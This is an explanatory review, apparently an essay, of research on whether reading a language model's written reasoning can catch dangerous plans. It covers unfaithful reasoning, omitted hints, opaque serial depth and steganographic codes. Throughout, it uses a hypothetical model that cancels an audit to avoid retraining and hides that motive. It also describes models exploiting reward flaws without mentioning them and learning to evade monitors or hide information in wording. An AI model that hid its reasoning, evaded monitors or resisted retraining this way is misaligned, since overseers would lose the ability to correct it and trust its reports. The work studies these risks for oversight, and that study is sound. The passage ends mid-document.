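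Each probe's score measures how reliably it ranked a case that would end in "yes" above one that would end in "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, the probes scored at least 0.988 for every model. They scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports questions and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models were working out more of the answer on that task as they wrote.

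To check that the probes had found something the models used, Cox and colleagues shifted the models' internal numbers toward the opposite answer. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large shifts in random directions. The written reasoning changed too. In one case, a model judging a statement about Lionel Messi supported its new answer by claiming that he was a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

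That is close to the rationalizing that the 2022 commenter described, although the researchers had imposed the conclusion. They also kept pushing the model toward it while the model wrote, so the reversals do not prove that the model's state before the first word had already determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts with no artificial bias.

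In *Reasoning Theater*, the most detailed study of large reasoning models, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer by applying a probe to its internal activity, by prompting it to answer immediately, and by having a separate language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

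On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, well before the reader of the text could identify the answer. The researchers call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of an answer but writes as if it were still deciding. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on. The resulting value is near 0 when the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model settles on it.

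DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a performativity score of 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning remained noticeably performative even on the harder questions. Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern across model sizes on MMLU. The probe could usually predict a larger model's answer earlier. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started close to chance, and the model settled on its answer much later.

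Two of DeepSeek-R1's transcripts show the difference. When the model was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe put its confidence in its answer above 90% before it wrote anything. It still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times. On a Python question, it first leaned towards the answer for an older version. At step 38 it identified the difference between versions, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's reading.

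Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that backtracking, sudden realizations and second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but their table shows a smaller difference than this suggests. On MMLU, these moments made up 2% of the steps when the model was highly confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. They also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

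The team also tested whether the rest of the reasoning was needed, by stopping the model once the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind most of the work, reports in its online *Reasoning Theater* summary that for DeepSeek-R1 this saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA it saved only 33%, with no loss of accuracy. Much of the writing on easy questions was therefore unnecessary, at least for the score.

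Goodfire stresses that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewarded the models for correct answers, not for stating an answer as soon as they reached it. Some of the extra text may be useful checking. But an overseer who reads a long comparison of four options will get the wrong idea of how the model chose.

How well the 2022 proposal would work depends on whether dangerous decisions are more like the easy questions or the hard ones. Deciding to cancel an audit to avoid retraining takes little computation, so a capable model might do it before writing anything. Hiding the cancellation from several departments for months would take planning, so the model would be more likely to need its written reasoning. None of these experiments tested either kind of decision, so this is only an extrapolation from exam questions.

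### Causal bypass

A model *bypasses* its reasoning if its answer does not depend on the text it has written. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tested for this by editing a model's internal activity but not its text. They ran the model on a prompt that included reasoning, replaced its activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from a matching prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens elsewhere.

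If the first fall is R and the second is C, the influence of the reasoning is (R − C) ÷ (R + C), with negative results counted as 0. Falls of 3 and 1 would give an influence of 0.5. The bypass score is 1 minus the influence.

Both factual questions tested had an influence of 0, which means the answer bypassed the written reasoning completely. The three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13, and the three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. This fits other evidence that models rely more on written reasoning when a task takes several steps.

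Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypass is "the dominant regime", but eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters cannot support that. They also give 0.375 as the highest influence in their text, although their table contains 0.564. A score of 0 does not always mean bypass. On two of the four prompts that scored 0, changing the random tokens also did a lot of damage, so the model may have been fragile. The published scores are averages over all the model's layers, and two arithmetic problems with low averages had individual layers where the influence reached its maximum of 1. The method is worth trying on larger models, but these results are weak evidence about how those models behave.

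### Testing the tests

We don't know how an ordinary model reaches its answers, so we can't directly check whether a test of its reasoning is right. Liu and colleagues therefore trained models to have known faults. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and three kinds of puzzle, including counting the business days between two dates. The puzzles were hard to solve without written reasoning. Another small model solved no more than 18% of them without it and more than 92% with it.

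For each fault, researchers trained a version of the model on 5,000 examples per puzzle. The post-hoc version received the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning that led up to it. A second version wrote its reasoning in a code. A third wrote reasoning about a different puzzle and then gave the correct answer to the original one, so any reasoning that helped it reach that answer had to happen inside the network.

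They then compared the probability of the model's answer before and after three interventions. *Necessity* measures what happens when the researchers remove the reasoning, *paraphrasability* when they reword it, and *substantivity* when they replace it with reasoning about an unrelated problem. If p is the original probability and q is the probability without reasoning, then:

Necessity = (log p − log q) ÷ −(log p + log q)

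Suppose the model gives its answer with a probability of 90% after reasoning and 30% without it. Necessity is then 0.84. If the reasoning makes no difference, necessity is 0. A high score does not always mean that the reasoning made a large practical difference, because a fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, almost the same as the fall from 90% to 30%. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model with its own scores before the extra training.

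Each of the three measures detected the fault it was meant to detect. Necessity fell in the model with post-hoc reasoning, rewording disrupted the model with coded reasoning, and the third model did about as well with unrelated reasoning as with its own. However, on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid, the effect of rewording weakened later in training.

The post-hoc version was also an easy case. Its prompt still contained the correct answer after the researchers removed its reasoning, so it could answer without the reasoning. When a model settles on an answer internally, the prompt doesn't contain that answer. The experiment shows that the measure works when the fault is obvious, but not how well it would find a subtle one.

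Liu and colleagues warn that reasoning without these three faults may still be unfaithful. For example, the budget model that relied on its written sums but left out its real motive could score high on necessity.

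## Does the written reasoning leave anything out?

An overseer who knows that the written reasoning causes the answer still doesn't know whether the reasoning is *complete*, meaning that it includes everything that influenced the answer. The budget model compared costs in writing but left out its goal of avoiding retraining. It would still pass the editing tests, because changing the figures it wrote would change its choice.

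No written reasoning is literally complete, because most of what happens in each pass through the network is never written down. For Lanham's proposal, the omission matters only if it includes something the overseer would have rejected. In the budget example, an experimenter could find the omission by telling the model that the audit could not lead to retraining and seeing whether its choice changed. But the experimenter would first have to suspect the motive.

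### Why a deception might have to be written down

In November 2022, three months after Lanham's post, the safety researcher Fabien Roger argued in *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight* that it would be hard for models to leave a dangerous plan out of their written reasoning. He labelled the post as speculation and limited the argument to models trained only to predict the next token of human text.

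Roger counted *serial* steps, which must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it gets about 96 serial steps to choose a token. A longer prompt lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add serial steps. Writing out a chain of 1,000 tokens does add them, allowing up to 96,000.

He compared the single pass to what psychologists call System 1, or intuition, and the written chain to System 2, or deliberate thought. Written steps had greatly helped Minerva with quantitative problems, which people solve by deliberating. But he knew of nobody who had used written steps to improve a model's translations, and the best human translators work by intuition.

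He believed that planning a deception takes deliberate thought, because the planner has to work out what other people would believe under different courses of action. An adult can easily fool a group of five-year-olds, but if the children could read the adult's every thought from the beginning, they would notice the intention as soon as the adult considered how to hide it. A model that reasons in text would be in the same position as that adult, since it would need many steps to work out why and how to hide its plan.

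In reply to a critic, Roger put the argument in four lines:

1. A model can't carry out advanced deception in fewer than 1,000 serial steps.
2. Written reasoning helps a model because people put useful information into theirs and the model imitates them. It would be surprising if the model also stored information there, by accident, in a form people can't read.
3. With written reasoning, a model can do AI research at a human level using fewer than 1,000 serial steps per token.
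4. Therefore, models will be able to do such research before they can deceive anyone silently.

He admitted the second line was less crisp than he would like. If the conclusion held, developers could use the first human-level models for alignment work and read all of their reasoning. They could restart any run in which a model considered killing people or hiding information, and shut the model down if this happened often.

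The argument depends mostly on its first line, which Roger supported with an intuition rather than a measurement. That line is plausible for an elaborate fraud, but not for a decision as simple as cancelling the audit. A model could do a lot of damage through small choices like that one, without forming a plan long enough to need writing down.

A stronger model might also get more done in the same number of steps. One commenter pointed out that human text often contains the results of thinking without the thinking, as an answer sheet for a maths test does. A model that learns to predict the answers learns to work out, without writing the steps, what took the writers some effort. Roger accepted that a large enough model could outdo people at everything by intuition alone, but he expected models that write their reasoning to reach human-level research well before that.

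Developers can also deliberately train a model to reason without writing out its steps. In the 2023 paper *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng and colleagues taught models to do inside their layers what a teacher model did in written steps. A version of GPT-2, small by the standards of the time, learned to multiply two five-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps, which even GPT-4 struggled to do. The method also reached 22% accuracy on the GSM8K math word problems without written steps.

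Roger's prediction about honest text excluded models trained with reinforcement learning. He wrote that such a model has opportunities to coordinate with itself, and could end up with a built-in deceptive plan that takes little thought to use. Developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so his prediction doesn't cover the models people most want to oversee. The counting argument still applies to them, because a standard model has to write to carry out a longer chain of steps.

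### The comparison with eliciting latent knowledge

Roger's argument was about what models were likely to do, while Lanham's first condition called for a test. The commenter who compared that condition to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was thinking about completeness. The test would have to show that the overseer was seeing all of the model's reasoning.

The Alignment Research Center explained ELK with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and is extremely good at predicting what the vault's camera will show. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks fine, but the system followed the thief's movements and may well contain the information that the diamond is gone. To extract that information, the developers train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions about the vault. They reward it for correct answers in cases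 where people can tell what happened.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score. One would report the information the system has, and the other would predict what a person would believe after watching the footage and report that instead. Their answers would differ only when the footage misleads people, and the developers have no correct answers to train on in those cases.

Researchers can tell that a model's written reasoning is incomplete only when they know of something that influenced the model and isn't in the text. Their tests therefore can't distinguish a model that writes down everything that influenced it from one that writes down everything a checker might discover but leaves out other influences.

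The proposal does not need a fully general test. Roger's argument suggests a weaker standard, under which the text has to contain disapproved reasoning only when that reasoning is too long for the model to do silently. Developers could check part of this without looking inside the network by giving the model the dangerous task, forbidding it to write anything first, and seeing whether it still succeeds. If it always fails, any successful run with writing allowed must have made some use of the text, though not necessarily in words that a reader would understand. This standard would miss a simple decision like cancelling the audit. The test also assumes that the model tries its best, and a model with something to hide might fail deliberately.

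For shorter reasoning, researchers can ask questions to which they already know the answer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes several such tests. In one, the experimenters sometimes change the prompt, and a reader has to tell from the reasoning whether they did. In another, the reader has to say which steps the model used to reach a correct answer to a hard question. In a third, the reader has to predict some property of the response.

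Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to know whether the text is understandable. They warn that even perfectly understandable text may not get a perfect score, because it may not contain the information the question asks about. These omissions complicate their test, but they are what anyone interested in completeness would want to measure.

### Cues that models use but don't mention

In the best-known experiments, researchers deliberately introduce the influence that the written reasoning leaves out. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added irrelevant cues to multiple-choice questions. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer.

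Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that earlier models did poorly on. Cues pointing to wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. One question asked whether it was plausible that Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered yes. With the cue, it wrote that the phrase was not common in soccer and probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf, and answered no. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

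Both models are long out of date, and neither was trained to reason at length. The design remains more useful than the results, and two groups applied it to reasoning models in 2025.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They then examined only the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Across seven kinds of cue, the reasoning models described the cue's influence much more often than any of the non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models, which predict human approval, makes responses less faithful.

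Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern in the examples. Others offered an answer the model should not have used, for instance by saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the solution. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the improper hints, the figures were 20% and 29%.

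Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which disclosed what had influenced it 59% of the time in one and 39% in the other. These figures are less inconsistent than they look, because the 59% comes from a single cue that seems authoritative, which might make a model more likely to cite it, while the 39% is an average over six hints. A model therefore doesn't have a single disclosure rate, and an overseer can't apply a figure for one kind of influence to another.

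Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when it mentioned it (about 1,440), which suggests that the models did not leave out the hints to save space. In many of the responses that omitted the hint, the model gave an elaborate argument for the hinted answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six artificial environments where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the training rewarded that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is the worst result of the group for an overseer, because reading the model's reasoning would rarely have revealed that it was exploiting a flaw in its training.

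Low disclosure rates are less damaging if the overseer can watch the same model many times. If a model mentions an improper hint in one use out of five, and each use is independent, the chance that it mentions the hint at least once in ten uses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the uses probably aren't independent. Omissions can be very consistent, as in the environments where the model almost never mentioned the hint, and at a disclosure rate of 2% the chance over ten uses is only 18%. Repeated observation also doesn't help when the first offence is the serious one.

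### Omissions without a planted cue

People who build AI systems seldom put the answer in the question, so all of these rates might result from an artificial setup. Without planting any answers, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. One answer should be yes and the other no, unless X and Y are the same size.

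Sometimes a model systematically said yes to both questions, or no to both, and each time wrote a coherent argument for its answer. The likeliest explanation is an unwritten leaning towards "yes" or "no" for that kind of question, with the argument made to fit. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. The rates were far lower for stronger models:

| Model | Pairs with contradictory answers |
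|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

DeepSeek-R1 omitted a planted hint most of the time, but contradicted itself on fewer than one pair in 250. These percentages measure different things. The hint studies count how often a model admits an outside influence that is known to have changed its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues count contradictions across all their pairs, and a contradiction appears only if some influence exists, is strong enough to override the facts, and pushes both answers the same way. An unwritten influence that happened to favour the true answer would not show up in the table, and neither would a bias against one of the two things compared, because the model's answers would be consistent in both cases.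 The low figures are encouraging about how often ordinary factual reasoning goes wrong, but they are little evidence of how complete the written reasoning is.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a second kind of omission in difficult mathematics. Some models guessed an answer and then used subtly illogical steps to make it look rigorously proven. A reader who misses the faulty steps will think the model derived an answer that it only guessed.

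*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues from similar evidence that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The studies above do support "not sufficient", at least for someone who wants to know why a model turned down a loan application. The whole problem in that case is a bias the model didn't write down, which can affect the decision without any reasoning steps. Lanham's overseer is instead trying to stop a model that is planning something, so the length of the missing reasoning matters.

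### Tasks that models can't do silently

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* gives two reasons to expect a model's plans to appear in its written reasoning. The first is that, in theory, a complicated enough computation has to go through the text. The second is that agents tend to write their plans down whether they need to or not. The hint studies tested only the second reason, because a model can copy an answer it has just been given without working through any steps, and so doesn't need to write the hint down. They found that models don't reliably write down what they don't need to.

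Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested the other reason in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. They reused the setups of earlier unfaithfulness experiments but made the bad behaviour too hard for the models to manage without written steps. The models then wrote out the steps, where a monitor could see them.

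Emmons and colleagues then tested whether models could hide the work if they tried, by asking them to do the task and also get past the monitor. The models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a related study in August 2025, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which Lanham co-wrote. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both studies used tasks on which a model does well only if it writes out its reasoning, and in both the models struggled to get past the monitor while still doing well.

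This result is stronger evidence for the 2022 proposal than the hint studies are against it, because the proposal was always about plans. But catching a model that was told to evade the monitor doesn't show that the monitor would catch one trained to evade it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that such training would eventually work. The result also depends on the task being too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and which tasks are that hard varies by model.

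### How much can happen between tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the counting argument into a definition. They treat everything a model does as one large circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark certain points in it as interpretable, including every token the model writes. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no interpretable point. Different circuits can compute the same thing, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for any computation. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the same thing gives an upper bound on the depth.

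They illustrate the counting with a toy network that has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero. That takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, all at once (1 step). It adds up the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the same function (1 step), which makes 4.
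- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because both pairs can be added at the same time, and adding a thousand numbers takes only ten. So a model can become much wider without becoming much deeper.

For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the upper bound is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the larger model's bound. Neither bound can be compared with Roger's limit of 1,000, because he counted layers and these steps are individual arithmetic operations.

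Complexity theory gives some support for his claim that planning takes many steps. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a model of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single pass. But such theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't tell us how large a plan fits into 11,662 steps.

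Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard model with L layers, an internal width of d and a text of S tokens, rounding each logarithm up:

Depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width raises it to 9,000, and doubling the number of layers instead raises it to 17,200. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the number of layers in open models has grown slowly in recent years. Roger predicted in 2022 that the number of layers would stay within the same order of magnitude for ten years if the basic design did not change.

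A change in design could raise this bound. Some experimental models do *latent reasoning*, in which the network feeds its internal numbers back in as the next input instead of writing a word. Each step adds to the depth, so if the larger Gemma model took 1,000 latent steps before answering, its bound would rise from 11,662 to more than 11 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a more extreme case, a model that keeps a memory of internal numbers from one conversation to the next. Such a model could extend a line of thought indefinitely, so no bound based on its size would apply.

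Depth limits how long a silent chain of reasoning can be, but not how much work a model does within it, as Deng's silent multiplication shows. Sheffield and colleagues note that folding written steps into a single pass leaves the depth unchanged. They designed the measure to ignore ordinary training so that developers can calculate it from a model's design before training starts. Oddly, this means that a chain of thought still counts as text even after training has turned it into gibberish.

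Direct tests show that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems without any written reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when the experimenter put meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, which matches the results of Lanham's 2023 tests with rows of dots. Filler allows more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so the gain hardly shows up as depth. But it means that a newer model can do useful work that an overseer can't see in the text, which contains only a row of numbers.

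OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early case of a design change that makes a model's reasoning harder to oversee. Sheffield and colleagues note that its reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and that nobody outside the company knows why. Some reports suggest that it uses a *looped* design, which sends the text through the same layers several times before producing a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But the models OpenAI released in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

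## Could the text carry hidden information?

Opaque serial depth limits how long a model can reason before it has to write something down, but that only helps an overseer who can read what the model writes. A model could record its intermediate steps in the wording of a text about something else and read them back on later passes. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) point out in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that such a model would no longer have to show its reasoning each time it ran out of layers. The text could then hide the long plans that Roger had expected to read in it.

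### How a code could arise by accident

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which A Ray posted in the same month as Lanham's proposal, explains how a model could develop such a code without any intent to deceive. There are many ways to express the same idea. For example, "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling" mean nearly the same thing. Ray calls this freedom in wording the *null space* of natural language. Optimization pressure strengthens anything in the text that correlates with a higher score, whether or not a person would see the connection.

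Ray describes a training procedure in which this could happen:

1. A model works through a task in several steps. The first step can see a fact that helps with the answer, and the later steps can't.
2. A program scores the final answers.
3. The successful chains of thought go into the training data, and the model trains on them.
4. A KL penalty keeps the model's word choices close to those of the original model.

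Suppose the tasks are true-or-false questions, and only the first step has access to the answer. The first step writes a note in which either phrase P or phrase Q would work, and it picks between them at random. The second step has to guess the answer from the note alone. Because of a quirk in the network, it guesses "true" 52% of the time after P and 48% of the time after Q.

Across 1,000 questions whose answer is "true", the 500 notes with P would lead to 260 correct guesses and the 500 with Q to 240. Among the successful chains, 52% of the notes for "true" answers would therefore contain P, and likewise 52% of those for "false" answers would contain Q. A model that copies these proportions writes P slightly more often than Q when the answer is "true". In the next round, this habit and the habit of guessing "true" after P reinforce each other. If nothing counteracts this, both reach 54%,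 then 58%, 65%, 78% and, in the sixth round, 93%.

Ray thought researchers who cared mainly about benchmark scores would miss the code unless they looked for it or it visibly damaged the writing.

### Does the KL penalty prevent it?

Ray claimed in the post that the penalty would push these correlations into the null space, "where they are not penalized". A commenter objected that KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each token, regardless of whether a person would consider two phrases equivalent.

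For a choice between phrases, the divergence is the sum, over all the phrases, of p × ln(p/r), where p is the trained model's probability of using a phrase and r is the probability under the original model, the reference. If the reference model finds P and Q equally likely, and the trained model always writes P when the answer is "true", the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is the same if the model always writes Q when the answer is "false". The divergence captures this pattern because training compares the two models on the same prompt, which contains the answer. Counting phrases across all prompts would not reveal it, because the model still uses each phrase half the time overall.

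So the penalty does apply to the code, and Ray agreed that any change in the model's probabilities would affect it. But the penalty may be too small to prevent the code. With a penalty weight of 0.1, signalling one bit adds a penalty of 0.069 (0.1 × ln 2). If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, replacing a coin-flip guess with a certain answer raises the expected reward by 0.5. The penalty may also apply to the second step's answer, which the reference model would have guessed at random. That would add another 0.069, for a total of 0.14. The weight would have to exceed 0.36 for the total penalty to be larger than the gain in reward.

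The penalty is also weak when the code is just starting. With both habits at 52%, the model's accuracy rises by 0.0008, from 0.5 to 0.5008. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.00016, a fifth of that gain.

Ray's revised claim was that hidden information would collect wherever the model was already uncertain, because encoding it there causes the least divergence from the reference model. Writing a phrase that the reference model would use only 1% of the time adds 4.6 nats of divergence, nearly seven times as much as choosing between two equally likely phrases. Ray added that divergence caused by a code would be hard to distinguish from divergence caused by ordinary improvement, since a model that gets better at a task also moves away from its reference model.

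The commenter expected the pressure to work in the opposite direction. Language models learn grammar quickly and ideas slowly, so a model predicts grammar much more confidently than ideas. The easiest way to use new information might therefore be to change what the text says. The commenter suggested looking for odd changes in grammar and wording, and perhaps penalizing changes in punctuation, common function words and synonyms more heavily. Ray liked the idea of an extra penalty, but replied that training changes all of these features to some degree anyway. Ray thought that only experiments could settle the question by this point.

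Another commenter asked why training would reward a hidden signal over an open one. A model that already has a useful fact can state it. In the true-or-false example, the first step could write the answer in the note, and the second step could read it there with no added penalty. The full code incurs a penalty of 2 × ln 2, so an open statement incurs a smaller one whenever the reference model would have made that statement more than a quarter of the time.

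This is a good reason to expect most ordinary reasoning to stay in the open. Ray accepted it for straightforward, human-like reasoning, but thought training might favor a hidden signal when the open version was unlikely under the reference model, for instance because it needed a new concept. The commenter saw more risk where a model takes notes on a passage and later answers from the notes alone, or where a system splits a question into subquestions and could hide the original question in them. The objection also no longer holds if training penalizes the open statement.

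### Pressure for short answers

In 2023 the writer Gwern, commenting on Roger's argument that GPTs think in plain sight, gave a reason why training might unintentionally penalize open reasoning. People who rate answers for RLHF prefer them to be both correct and short, but models of that time often needed a long answer to get a question right and got it wrong when they answered briefly.

However, most tokens are easy to predict and leave a model with spare computation. Gwern argued that RLHF would push the model to use it. If some trivial feature of the opening words happened to correlate with a better guess at the answer, training would reward both. The correlation could strengthen until the model was encoding the intermediate steps of a multiplication in a polite preamble, and raters would approve of the reply because it was brief and correct.

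Gwern also argued that a code needs to arise only once. Text from a model that used it would end up on the web, and later models would learn the code because it would help them predict that text. So Gwern expected steganography, or something stranger, to emerge within a few years. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel write in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. That counts somewhat against the forecast, although Gwern had already asked how anyone would know if it had emerged.

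Reasoning models also face less pressure to compress their reasoning now, because they usually write at length before giving a short answer. Gwern's argument still applies where developers penalize long reasoning.

### Defences proposed in 2022

Hoagy, a commenter on Ray's post, had been working on a similar problem for a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, and proposed four defences. One was to have another language model reword the text while preserving its meaning. In the true-or-false example, this would swap P and Q more or less at random, so they would carry no information to the second step.

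Hoagy also suggested using several separately trained models that have to respond to each other's thoughts, which makes it harder for them to share a code. If Gwern was right about codes spreading through web text, this would help less, because separately trained models often learn from much of the same text.

The third proposal was to randomly delete parts of the reasoning, so that a model couldn't rely on a particular combination of sentences. The fourth was to let the model pass along a few extra numbers, exempt them from the training pressure, and concentrate interpretability work on them. The model could then use these numbers, instead of the text, to carry information that is hard to put into words.

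Ray thought all four could work in principle but considered it too early for them. Nobody had yet shown that the problem existed.

### Teaching a code and rewording it away

Roger and Greenblatt cite a precedent from outside language. Work from 2017 found that CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one style to another and back, learned to hide subtle information in the converted image, which helped it reconstruct the original. Its developers had rewarded only the quality of the result.

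Roger and Greenblatt then showed that a language model could be taught to use a code. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on examples of flattery, in which the answers to political questions matched the user's politics. The user gave only a birth year, an age, and whether they had liked the president elected when they were that age, so the model had to work out the election year to infer the user's politics.

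A version trained to answer directly, using 2,000 examples, matched the user's views 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Another version learned to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year. It matched the user's views an average of 80% of the time over six training runs, and its answers contained no visible reasoning about the user. A control version that opened with one of the same sentences at random did no better than the direct one, so the gain came from the information in the sentence and not from the extra words.

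Even with worked examples, two of the six runs never learned to use the code accurately. The experiment shows that hidden intermediate steps can help a model. It provides little evidence about how often such steps would arise by themselves, because the researchers designed the code.

They also tested rewording as a defence. Since no available model could hide information well, they wrote programs to do it, mostly using GPT-4, and had the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the results. They then measured how much of the hidden message a decoder could still recover. For long messages, they estimate this amount as roughly the message's length multiplied by the share of attempts in which the decoder recovers the whole message.

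Rewording almost always left less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer. Combined with a penalty for suspicious-looking answers, it left no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). That is far too little for a long hidden calculation, but 3 bits can distinguish eight messages, and one bit is enough for the budget model to mark a job as a threat to its goals. The figure is also an average, so 2 bits could mean that a complete 30-bit message got through about once in 15 attempts.

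The defence of rewording GPT-4's answers with the weaker model added 5% to the bill, at October 2023 prices, and 50% to the waiting time. It hardly affected the quality of mathematical explanations but lowered the quality score on open-ended requests by 8%.

A more serious difficulty is that the rewording model must be too weak to recognise a code and preserve it. If the best models become far more capable than the best model that can be trusted to reword their text, the weaker model may not understand the text well enough to reword it safely. For example, it might suspect that the order of two instructions in a computer program carries a message, but be unable to tell whether swapping them would break the program.

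In December 2023, *Some negative steganography results* reported attempts to train language models to develop hidden codes. In one, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue a film review in a way that let a second model tell whether the prompt had called the review red or blue. The second model never did better than chance, but GPT-2 did learn to use colour-related words when the researchers planted some in the training data.

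In the other experiment, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo write answers meant to let a second copy of the model tell whether the user was over 40. He then trained the first copy on the successful answers that contained no obvious hint of the user's age. After six rounds, the second copy still did no better than chance. When he allowed obvious hints, its accuracy rose above 70%.

These results are weak, as the author acknowledges. The experiments took a couple of days, and the author reported having little expertise in reinforcement learning. One commenter pointed out that neither experiment had a positive control, a version of the setup that did produce a code. Without one, nobody could tell whether hidden codes are hard to learn or the training was too weak. The author later added a note that a 2024 study, *Hidden in Plain Text*, had produced codes in similar setups, and that these codes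 seemed easy for people to understand.

### Looking for a code in a trained model

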